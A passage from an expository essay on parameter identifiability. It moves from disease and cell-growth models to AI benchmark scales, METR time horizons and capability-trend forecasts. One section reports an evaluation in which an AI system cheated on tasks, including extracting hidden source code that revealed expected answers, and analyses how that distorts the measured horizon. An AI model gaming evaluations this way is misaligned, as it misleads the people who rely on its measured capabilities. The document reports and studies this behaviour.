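The index was high when relative survival was the only target. When Alarid-Escudero and colleagues added a second target, the ratio between the two living states over time, the index fell to 3.5 and the profiles had a single peak. At that value, adjusting one parameter can cancel about 60% of the effect of a small change in the other. Modellers disagree about what index is too high. *Modeling of Gap Gene Expression in Drosophila Kruppel Mutants* uses a cutoff of 7, which allows about 80% cancellation, and *Investigating phloem transport dynamics in Arabidopsis through compartmental modelling* uses 15, which allows about 91%.

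The profile is stronger evidence here than the collinearity index, which, like the rank of the sensitivity matrix, can't detect a separate solution elsewhere. The index can also vary greatly from one parameter set to another. In a plant epidemic model from *Practical Identifiability of Plant Growth Models*, the index for one pair of parameters was 3.3 at the reference values, but its estimated mean was about 1,500. A few extreme values may account for much of that mean, but a low index at a single point is still weak evidence that the parameters are identifiable.

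The second target helps distinguish the two parameters because it depends on them differently. After ten cycles, 32% of the survivors are free of metastases if the cancer spreads early and 74% if it spreads late. Following thousands more patients until they died would not help tell these cases apart, but scanning 20 survivors would probably be enough if scans detected metastases reliably, since the gap is about four standard errors.

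When no second target is available, a modeller may use outside knowledge. *Incorporating Additional Evidence as Prior Information to Resolve Non‐Identifiability* (Semochkina and Walsh, 2025) shows how to use expert opinion and external data as priors when calibrating disease models, with cervical cancer and human papillomavirus in Ireland as the example. In the three-state model, a prior that made late spread very unlikely would leave one solution and one preferred drug, but that choice would come entirely from the prior. This seems reasonable if the prior is based on a study of similar patients. If it is a guess, the modeller should show the decision maker both columns of the table.

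A search range can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The tutorial lets both probabilities vary between 0.04 and 0.16. If it had limited the probability of metastasis to values below 0.08, the search would have found only late spread, and the model would have looked identifiable.

### The same early epidemic, different policies

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible. If people transmit the infection at rate β and recover at rate γ, the number infected grows exponentially at rate β − γ. If health services detect a share ρ of them, and I is the number infected at the start, the number of known current cases after t days is

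ρI·exp((β − γ)t)

Case counts during this phase determine only two quantities, the starting level ρI and the growth rate β − γ, which depend on four unknowns. A hundred known cases at the start could be a tenth of 1,000 infections or half of 200. A growth rate of 0.2 per day, which doubles the cases every three and a half days, could come from β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 or from β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2.

| | β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.4, γ = 0.2 |
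|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number, β/γ | 3 | 2 |
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 5 days |
| Immune share needed to stop growth | 67% | 50% |
| Growth rate after a 60% cut in transmission | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Share eventually infected without any measures | 94% | 80% |

A forecast of next week's cases is reliable if behaviour doesn't change and few people have become immune, because it depends only on the starting level and the growth rate. Early case counts can't reliably predict the effect of closing schools, because two sets of parameter values can fit them equally well but respond differently to closures. If closures cut transmission by 60%, cases keep growing under one set, doubling about every 35 days, and halve about every 17 days under the other. Early counts can't reliably predict the epidemic's final size either, because without closures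 the two epidemics diverge only once the supply of susceptible people runs down.

Trade-offs like this can be hidden in plausible epidemic models, even with data from a whole outbreak. In the plant epidemic model, two of the five parameters, μ and d, had a collinearity index of about 42. Although the two values of μ differ by a factor of 24, setting μ to 0.096 and d to 0.246 gave a curve of infected plants nearly indistinguishable from the one with μ at 0.004 and d at 0.43, and both curves were consistent with the data.

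Many COVID-19 infections caused no symptoms and so never appeared in the counts. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo and colleagues (2022) developed a way to trace how uncertainty in the data affects both the parameters and the unmeasured variables. They found different degrees of identifiability even in models with few compartments, and argued that a lack of identifiability in a realistic COVID-19 model may prevent reliable predictions. This finding doesn't show whether better-determined models would have changed governments' decisions.

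The decision determines which additional measurement would help. Testing a random sample of the population for current infection would determine ρ, which a hospital planner might need to estimate total infections from known cases. Knowing ρ would not help a minister decide whether a 60% cut in transmission is enough, because both columns of the table are compatible with any value of ρ. The minister needs the average infectious period, which clinical studies can measure by following patients.

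### Choosing the next measurement

These examples suggest a general procedure. The modeller collects parameter sets that fit the existing data but give different answers to the question of interest, simulates every measurement that would be feasible, and looks for the one on which the simulations differ most relative to its error. If two parameter sets predict y₁ and y₂ for a measurement with standard deviation σ, the score for that measurement is

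(y₁ − y₂)²/σ²

This score is the expected increase in misfit from using the wrong parameter set instead of the right one. A measurement with a score of zero does not help distinguish the two sets, however cheap or precise it is.

Raue, Becker and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability and observability analysis for experimental design in nonlinear dynamical models*, simulate the unmeasured variables using parameter sets from the profile likelihoods, as in the JAK-STAT study. A new measurement would be informative where the simulated curves spread apart, and the width of the spread shows how precise the measurement needs to be.

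They applied this to the erythropoietin receptor model from the previous section. The model fitted its initial 16 data points well, with a misfit of 6.55, despite its non-identifiable parameters. Along the profile of one of these, the hormone's binding rate, all the unmeasured concentrations changed by a common factor, so the data did not determine their absolute scale. Adding the initial hormone concentration resolved the structural non-identifiability. Measuring the hormone inside the cells then gave a finite interval for the one parameter still undetermined, the rate at which cells return the hormone to the outside.

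Raue and Timmer (2010), in *Identifiability analysis and experimental design for dynamical models in systems biology*, consider it often inefficient to collect more readings of the same kind, even when those readings would eventually determine a parameter. The growth example supports this view, since a single later reading was enough to rule out unlimited growth.

With this procedure, as with all methods that compare a few parameter sets, a measurement that separates the chosen sets may not rule out others that the modeller didn't simulate. The way to find these is to refit the model and profile the prediction again after each new measurement.

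### Using an intervention as a measurement

Sometimes no feasible measurement separates the parameters as long as the system runs undisturbed. An experimenter can then disturb it. Liu and colleagues worked out which disturbances are informative for their model of dividing and dying cells. If C is the density of cells, r the division rate, δ the death rate and K the capacity of the dish, the model is

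C′ = (r − δ)C − (r/K)C²

Counts determine only r − δ and r/K. A dish with r = 0.45, δ = 0.15 and K = 3,900 therefore gives the same counts as one with r = 0.3, no cell death (δ = 0) and K = 2,600. Both populations level off at 2,600 cells per square millimetre.

Adding a toxin that kills cells at a known extra rate does not help identify the original death rate, because it subtracts the same amount from r − δ in both populations and leaves r/K unchanged. With an extra death rate of 0.1 per hour, both populations level off at 1,733. Reducing the nutrients so that the capacity falls by 1,200 does distinguish them, because one population then levels off at 1,800 and the other at 1,400.

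What matters is whether the disturbance adds a fixed amount to a parameter or multiplies it by a fixed factor:

| Parameter changed | By a known amount | By a known factor |
|---|---|---|
| Division rate r | Separates the parameters | Separates the parameters |
| Death rate δ | Does not | Separates the parameters |
| Capacity K | Separates the parameters | Does not |

A toxin that increases the death rate δ by half, for example, lowers r − δ by δ/2, so the modeller can calculate δ from the size of the drop. A drug trial can therefore determine a parameter of a disease model only if the modeller knows how the drug acts and how strongly. Liu and colleagues point out that if the strength is unknown, it becomes another parameter to estimate, which can cancel the benefit of the experiment. They suggest first testing the disturbance on a system whose dynamics are already known.

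The size and timing of the reduction in capacity also matter. Liu and colleagues simulated a 25-hour experiment with counts every 15 minutes and an error of 20 cells per square millimetre. Lowering the capacity by 50 for part of the experiment curved the profiles slightly but left the confidence intervals unbounded. Lowering it by 200 made all three intervals finite, and lowering it by 400 made them narrower. A reduction at the start of the experiment failed because the capacity has little effect while cells are sparse. Reductions that were too brief or too long also failed, because the experimenter needs enough counts both with and without the reduction.

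They also give a quick rule for timing the reduction in capacity. The counts are most sensitive to the capacity from about hour 13 to the end, and the reduction should cover roughly half of that period. This matched the full profile calculation, in which one of the best designs lowered the capacity from hour 6.3 to 18.7 and another from hour 19.5 to the end. But the rule uses only the sensitivity to one parameter at a time. For the toxin, it leads to an early dose, which would provide no information, so a modeller has to check structural identifiability before using the rule.

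The best new experiment changes if counts from an undisturbed experiment already exist. Liu and colleagues took the two sets of parameter values above and searched for the disturbance that maximised the squared difference between their predictions, minus a penalty for using it. The best disturbance lowered the capacity as far as possible from about hour 9.5 to hour 23.3, because the earlier experiment had already shown how the cells grow at full capacity. Switching the reduction on and off once scored over 99% as high as a disturbance that could vary freely. When they changed the division rate instead, on-off switching scored only about 72% as high.

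These results come from simulations, and the designs assume particular true values for the parameters that the experiment is supposed to measure. Liu and colleagues call this assumption a key limitation and suggest designing for a range of plausible values instead. Until someone does so, an experimenter could compute the design for several of the parameter sets that fit the data and choose a disturbance that works reasonably well for all of them.

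### What carries over to other fields

The condition for a safe prediction involves only the model, the data and the prediction, so it is the same in any field. The distinction between forecasting an undisturbed system and forecasting the effect of a change also applies in any field. An economist or a technology forecaster can profile a prediction the same way an epidemiologist would.

Gutenkunst and colleagues found well-constrained predictions in a model of one signalling pathway, fitted to many measurements at once. A model calibrated to a single trend has much less data behind it, so its predictions may be less well constrained. Profiles compare parameter sets only within one set of equations, so the interval for a prediction leaves out any error in the equations themselves. Biologists can often test the parts of a model separately, for instance by measuring how fast a hormone binds to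 its receptor in isolation. Where the equations are a guess, the omitted error may be the largest source of error in the prediction.

The remedies depend even more on the field. Doctors and biologists can count metastases, infections and cells, so a hidden variable in the model often corresponds to something they could measure. A variable such as general ability has no scale apart from the tests used to infer it, so measuring it "directly" would mean giving another test. Experimenters can also grow a new dish of cells and disturb it, but they can't rerun a historical trend. People can sometimes still create a second metric, as with trials that measure how much an AI system helps its users. Otherwise, a forecaster may have to wait until the trend reaches the point where the competing fits diverge, which may be too late for the decision.

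## What benchmark scores determine about a model's capability

Researchers usually infer an AI system's capability from test scores with item response models, which come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who took tests of different difficulty. In these models, the chance of success on a test item depends on the test-taker's ability and on the item's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply that chance rises with ability).

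Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks rather than single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the score curve from the section on algebra, but without the growth over time. C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

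### One score, three unknowns

One system's score on one benchmark determines only α(C − D). Adding thousands of questions of the same kind would measure the score more precisely but wouldn't separate α, C and D. Testing the same system on other benchmarks doesn't help either, because each benchmark adds one score and two more unknowns, its own α and D.

Each additional system tested on the same benchmark adds one score and one unknown, the system's capability, so the benchmark's slope α and difficulty D stay undetermined. A modeller can set α = 1 and D = 0, which makes each system's capability the log-odds of its score, ln(score/(1 − score)). Any scores strictly between 0% and 100% then fit perfectly, so they cannot show that the model is wrong. Ho and colleagues note that a capability scale built from one benchmark is essentially this transformation, so it adds no information to the scores.

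### What overlapping benchmarks add

The position changes when several systems take several of the same benchmarks. Suppose three systems take benchmark A, and two of them have also taken benchmark B:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 12% | 12% |
| System 2 | 50% | 27% |
| System 3 | 88% | not yet tested |

If we set the slope of A to 1 and its difficulty to 0, the three capabilities are −2, 0 and 2. On B, the log-odds are −2 for system 1 and −1 for system 2. Two units of capability therefore raise the log-odds by one, so B has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 2. The model predicts that system 3 will score 50% on B, and a very different score would be evidence against the model.

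Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, with only 253 unknowns after fixing two values by convention. But the benchmarks also need enough systems in common. If only system 1 had scores on both A and B, a change in B's slope could still offset a change in its difficulty. If no system had scores on both, A and B would give two unrelated scales. Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues left out systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

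Even with overlap, the difficulty of a very hard benchmark is hard to estimate from early scores. Suppose the best system so far has a capability of 2 and scores 1.8% on a new benchmark. The benchmark could have a difficulty of 6 and a slope of 1, or a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 2. A system with a capability of 1 would score 0.7% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, a difference that a test of a few hundred questions could hardly detect. A future system with a capability of 4 would score 12% in the first case and 50% in the second. Like the ceiling in the growth example, the difficulty is structurally identifiable, given the conventions, but the early data barely constrain it. Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Their error bars show how far an estimate can move before the misfit rises by 5%. That threshold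 isn't based on the noise in the scores, so the bars are only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

Even with overlap, a modeller can shift all the capabilities and difficulties together, or rescale them and adjust the slopes to compensate, without changing any predicted score. The modeller therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Rescaling by a negative factor reverses the scale, so the weakest systems get the highest numbers.

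Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit of their capability scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds a similar scale to study how fast AI services are getting cheaper, but takes the zero and unit from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | Ho and colleagues | Zhu |
|---|---|---|
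| Systems | 179 | 782 |
| Scores | 1,324 | 4,605 |
| Benchmark with slope 1 and difficulty 0 | WinoGrande | GPQA Diamond |
| Other benchmarks | Fits them all together | Fits ten "anchor" benchmarks first, then holds them fixed while fitting the rest |

Under either convention, a system's capability is the log-odds of its predicted score on the reference benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5, which corresponds to a predicted 93% on WinoGrande, and 1.60 for GPT-4, which corresponds to 83%. Neither number means much alone, as they acknowledge, but ratios of differences between capabilities don't depend on the convention. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 whichever benchmark sets the unit.

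Zhu's ten anchors set the scale's zero and unit. They also link older systems to newer ones, because each has at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after. Holding the anchors fixed stops new benchmarks with few scores from distorting that link. But Zhu points out that any defect in an anchor carries over to the whole scale.

### Same ranking, different spacing

Six of the nine anchors that one of the tests could check behaved differently for systems released at different times, which might mean that some systems had seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed those six anchors and fitted the scale again, the ranking of systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions.

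The estimated fall in prices changed much more. Zhu estimates it by relating the logarithm of each system's price to its capability and the month, so the month effects show how prices change at constant capability. Changing the zero or unit of the capability scale can't affect this estimate. But removing the six anchors also changed the spacing between systems and how strongly price depends on capability. With a standard correction for measurement error in capability, these changes cut the estimated annual fall from about 53% to about 30%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate went from about 40% to about 29%, a change that could be due to chance.

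The spacing between systems' capabilities also depends on the assumed curve. With a single benchmark, a logistic curve makes the step from 88% to 98% about as large as the step from 50% to 88%, while a curve based on the normal distribution makes it about a quarter smaller. Both curves rank the systems identically and fit the scores perfectly. Several overlapping benchmarks can provide some evidence about which curve is better. Forecasts that extrapolate capability along a line depend on the spacing as well as the ranking.

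### Profiling one system at a time

A company deciding whether to use an AI system may have no scores from other systems to help estimate question difficulty. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) instead had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demands of cognitive capabilities such as memory or planning. Questions that demand a lot of one capability often demand a lot of others, which makes the capabilities hard to separate, so the researchers merged 16 of them into eight.

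Knowing the demands of each question doesn't make every parameter identifiable. In a simplified model with one capability c, the log-odds of success on a question with demand d are κ(c − λd), where λ is the extra difficulty per level of demand and κ is the weight of the gap between capability and difficulty. The answers determine only κc and κλ. For example, κ = 1, λ = 1 and c = 3 give the same predictions as κ = 2, λ = 0.5 and c = 1.5. When a question needs several capabilities, each has its own weight, and a system might succeed because it is strong in one capability or because that capability has a larger weight.

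Prunty and colleagues set all the weights and λ to 1, so comparisons between capabilities depend partly on this choice. Across six systems, their average estimate is 5.59 for factual memory and 0.29 for keeping track of objects, but different weights could change that gap. In the simplified version, fixing κ alone would be enough. Fixing λ as well assumes that each extra level of demand divides the odds of success by about 2.7, which the data could contradict.

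The data determine a system's relative strengths and weaknesses, but not its overall level. The full model adds a constant, the intercept, to the log-odds of every answer, so raising all eight capabilities by the same amount and lowering the intercept by that amount changes no prediction.

Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 artificial systems with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities. When they gave each system its own intercept, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the shapes but only 0.12 for the overall levels. Comparisons of which of two systems suited a task better were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When all the systems shared one intercept, the correlation for levels rose to 0.98 and the comparisons were right 90% of the time.

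Even with separate intercepts, the variance of the least certain capability was 71% smaller under the posterior than under the prior, so the posteriors would have been a poor way to detect that the data don't determine the average of the capabilities. As in the example of a + b, each capability looks fairly well determined because the data determine the differences between the capabilities and the priors make an extreme average improbable.

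Sharing an intercept has two drawbacks. It requires data from several systems, though the method was meant to need data from only one. It also assumes that the intercept is the same for all of them, which was true of the simulated systems by construction. If a real system often loses marks for badly formatted answers, whatever the question, a shared intercept would make all its capabilities look weaker. The researchers say that the simulation tests whether the method can recover its own parameters, not whether its assumptions hold for real tasks.

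### An easy question or a missed error

Human experts may eventually be unable to write or mark questions that are hard enough for the best systems. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the systems test one another. One system writes a mathematics question and must give an answer that survives criticism from the others. A second system then answers the question, and the first system looks for errors in that answer. A panel of other systems judges any claimed error, and people decide when its members disagree.

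An answer can survive criticism because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake. The first should lower the author's score for writing questions and the second should lower the critic's score for finding errors, but the recorded result is the same in both cases. Since the author of a question also critiques its answers, the results always combine these two abilities, just as b and c are combined in the model with slope bc.

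Marro and colleagues therefore merge them into one "benchmarker strength". The log-odds that an answer survives equal the answerer's strength minus the author's benchmarker strength, minus an adjustment for the question. They set the scale's zero point by making the answerers' strengths average 0.

With eight systems and 352 planned questions, the estimates of answerer strength were sensible. They had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. But a high benchmarker strength doesn't show whether a system writes hard questions or is good at finding errors, which someone choosing a system to check proofs would need to know.

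Marro and colleagues suggest a way to partly separate a benchmarker's skill at finding errors from the effect of its questions. If one critic finds a real error in an answer that another critic accepted, the question can't explain the difference. Their model doesn't include this comparison, but they did compare the systems' criticisms with GPT-5.4's judgements. Agreement ranged from 88% to 96%, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. If GPT-5.4's judgements are reliable, the systems differ much less in finding errors than in answering, so differences in benchmarker strength may come mostly from the questions.

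### Human working time as difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Each system usually attempts each task eight times. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

and fits h and β separately for each system. At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

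Because the task lengths come from outside the AI results, both parameters, β and h, are identifiable, and h is in ordinary units of time. Success rates at two task lengths are enough to calculate them. If a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −1.39 while ln t rises by 2.77, so β = 1 and h = 4 hours.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. To find the horizon for any success rate p, we solve the equation for t:

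ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

t = h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). In the example, it is one hour.

The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the 20% horizon is h·4^(1/β), and the 20% and 80% horizons always multiply to h², however the system performs on easy and hard tasks. METR warns that doing better on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose a system makes equally many attempts at tasks of one, four and 16 hours and succeeds 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If its success rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 50% and its success rates on the shorter tasks stay the same, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower. The 50% horizon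 rises to about ten hours, but the 80% horizon falls to about half an hour.

The formula also gives horizons for success rates that the data barely constrain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, which would imply a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. METR considers such horizons impossible to fit without much larger and better benchmarks, with about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

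Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because two tasks that take people equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A system's horizon therefore depends on the kind of task in the suite.

### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

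In March 2026, METR published tests of how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% time horizon, was the most sensitive to these choices because the suite had no tasks over 30 hours and few that were hard enough for the model.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
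| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope shared by all systems | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Tasks not publicly available only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Correction for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |

Removing failures on short tasks improves the system's record but lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there have a large effect on the fit. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 3.0 at 95%. The fitting program reduces this loss by making the whole curve shallower. Because there are few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

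METR tried about ten other ways to fit the success rates, including curves that allow more failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon.

METR then compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The logistic curve with one slope for all systems had the lowest error on both measures. This suggests that the data are too noisy to justify estimating a slope for each system. If all systems share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system, so reporting it as well adds nothing to a comparison between them.

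The tests followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's program, which until early March 2026 had added a penalty proportional to β² that made all the curves too shallow. Such a penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the slope centred on zero, so it had the most effect where the data were weak. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier ones less.

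Errors in the task lengths may matter more. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts take between one-third and three times the true time. Researchers' estimates for tasks no one has completed are even less certain. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best systems. METR corrects for this by adding more error, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating backwards, but it considers the result very uncertain.

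Almost all these values fall within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. Those intervals reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite, which METR regards as the largest source of uncertainty. In support of this view, the 50% horizon fell 40% when METR excluded public tasks, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

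### When a system cheats

A further choice is what to count as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and found more cheating than in any public system it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, for example, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
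|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as success | over 270 h | not given |

The results differ by a factor of at least 24 even though the attempts and the equation are the same. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the system couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have. An attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show which is true, so the system would have to attempt the task again where it can't cheat.

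METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other systems, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### One capability or several

All the scales so far that give each system one number rest on the assumption that one number is enough to describe its capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true and say they assume it for simplicity. In their results, some of Anthropic's Claude systems did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini systems showed the opposite pattern.

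*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested the assumption on scores from a public leaderboard. The main analysis used 96 versions of AI systems that had results on all twelve benchmarks, four of which were meant to reflect paid professional work. Some of the 96 were the same system with different settings.

Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Zhu had decided in advance to keep a factor only if it explained more variation than one extracted from random data of the same size, and only one factor did. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

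Zhu also hid each of the professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and the eight other benchmarks showed a similar gain on average. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately, the average did better.

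These findings are compatible because the rule for keeping factors is strict. With 96 rows of data, a second factor needed a strength of 1.57 to be kept, and it reached 0.91. A real but modest second capability could easily miss that threshold and still improve predictions, so the failure to find a second factor is weak evidence that there is only one capability.

If two abilities rise together in every system tested, they can't be identified separately from the scores, and a single number will fit well. This may partly explain the good fit here, because newer systems tend to be better at everything. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. A single number that fitted all earlier systems could still predict badly for a system trained mainly for one kind of work.

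In November 2026, METR published a new set of evaluations, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should help determine the part of the success curve that was poorly constrained for Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, longer than any task in the old suite.

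In one open-ended task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If systems can finish programming work that takes a person a week but fail at shorter tasks that need judgement, the time a task takes a person is not enough to predict whether a system will succeed.

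## What one capability trend says about the future

A common way to forecast AI is to plot one measure of capability against release date and extend the trend until it reaches some important level. METR's time horizon suits this purpose because its unit is human working time and it has no upper limit. The forecaster has to choose a curve and decide how long the horizon must be before some kind of work counts as automated. Measured horizons provide some evidence about the curve but none about that threshold.

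### Four curves through the same data

METR estimates a horizon for each system and then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) combines both steps in a single Bayesian item response model, in which each of METR's tasks has its own difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but each task has its own deviation from that trend, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. One standard deviation of this extra difficulty had the same effect as making a task 4.7 times as long.

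Ability follows a curve over release date, and each system deviates from that curve by its own amount. Because difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time, the horizon grows exponentially if ability rises in a straight line. If the curve bends upwards, the horizon grows superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

The author tried four shapes for the ability curve and compared them with a predictive score. To compute it, the model predicts each result from the other results, and the score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. The four scores were within about six points of each other. The average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes was also nearly the same for all four, at about 0.067. The forecasts were very different:

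| Shape of ability over time | Parameters | One-month horizon, 95% interval | 125-year horizon, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | 3 | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

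These dates are for 50% success. The threshold of 125 years comes from a forecast of when AI will fully automate coding, described below.

Each interval assumes that its shape is correct, so no row includes the uncertainty about the shape.

The similar scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the model gives each system its own deviation from the curve and so can match that system's results whatever the curve looks like. If the score leaves out one task result at a time, as is usual, the model can still estimate the system's ability from its other results, and the shape of the trend hardly matters. A harder test would leave out every result from the newest systems and forecast them from the older systems' results.

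The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost identical to the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law gave a more definite result. It allows growth slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured faster growth. But this holds only among power laws, because the saturating curve, which eventually flattens out, fitted about as well.

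### Older systems and uncertain task lengths

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's paper on time horizons, objected that the re-analysis used only part of METR's estimates, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the curves to fit the early years badly, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly superlinear power law would fit best over the whole period.

The author refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and the scores were even closer, within about three points. Growth sped up in 2024, and none of the curves fit that kink well. The author preferred to keep the shorter record because of the kink, and didn't try two straight lines joined there.

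A kink and a smooth upward bend both explain why growth was faster after 2024, but they lead to different forecasts because growth continues at the new rate after a kink and keeps getting faster on a smooth bend. Straight-line forecasts also depend on the period used for the fit. Kwa, writing for METR, extends the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months to a one-month horizon in 2030. The linear fit to the shorter record has a doubling time of 4.3 months and reaches a one-month horizon around September 2028.

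Errors in the task lengths can also make exponential growth look superexponential. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, from one hour to two, four and eight. If METR's task lengths are right up to two hours, 50% too long at four hours and twice the true length at eight, the measured horizons will be 1, 2, 6 and 16 hours. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times. The re-analysis treats all the task lengths as known, so its intervals are too narrow, as its author acknowledges.

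Release dates can mislead in the same way. The AI 2027 forecast noted that OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its main training, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one month, and took this as a reason to expect faster growth. But if the delay shrinks from seven months to one between two models released 24 months apart, the models finished training 30 months apart. A doubling time of five months measured by release dates would then be 6.25 months measured by when training finished. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to drop the argument after a critic pointed out that it supported the opposite conclusion.

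### When the level matters less than the shape

The re-analysis and METR's method give very different 80% horizons. For a recent system, which Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5, he compared METR's value of 42 minutes with two from the re-analysis. These were about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, and about five minutes for a task picked at random. The second is much lower because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR built a separate Bayesian model that also averaged over tasks of different difficulty, and got values about twice METR's. He suspected that the re-analysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

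This disagreement has a modest effect on forecasts. If growth is exponential, dividing every horizon by the same number delays every future date by the same amount. The gap between 110 minutes and five minutes is a factor of 22, or about four and a half doublings, which takes 19 months at 4.3 months each. That is close to the 20-month gap in the re-analysis, where the linear trend reaches a 125-year horizon at 80% success in December 2032 for typical tasks and in August 2034 for random ones. Switching from a linear to a quadratic trend, with the same definition of the horizon, brings forward the date for typical tasks by almost three years, to February 2030.

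### A curve that becomes infinite

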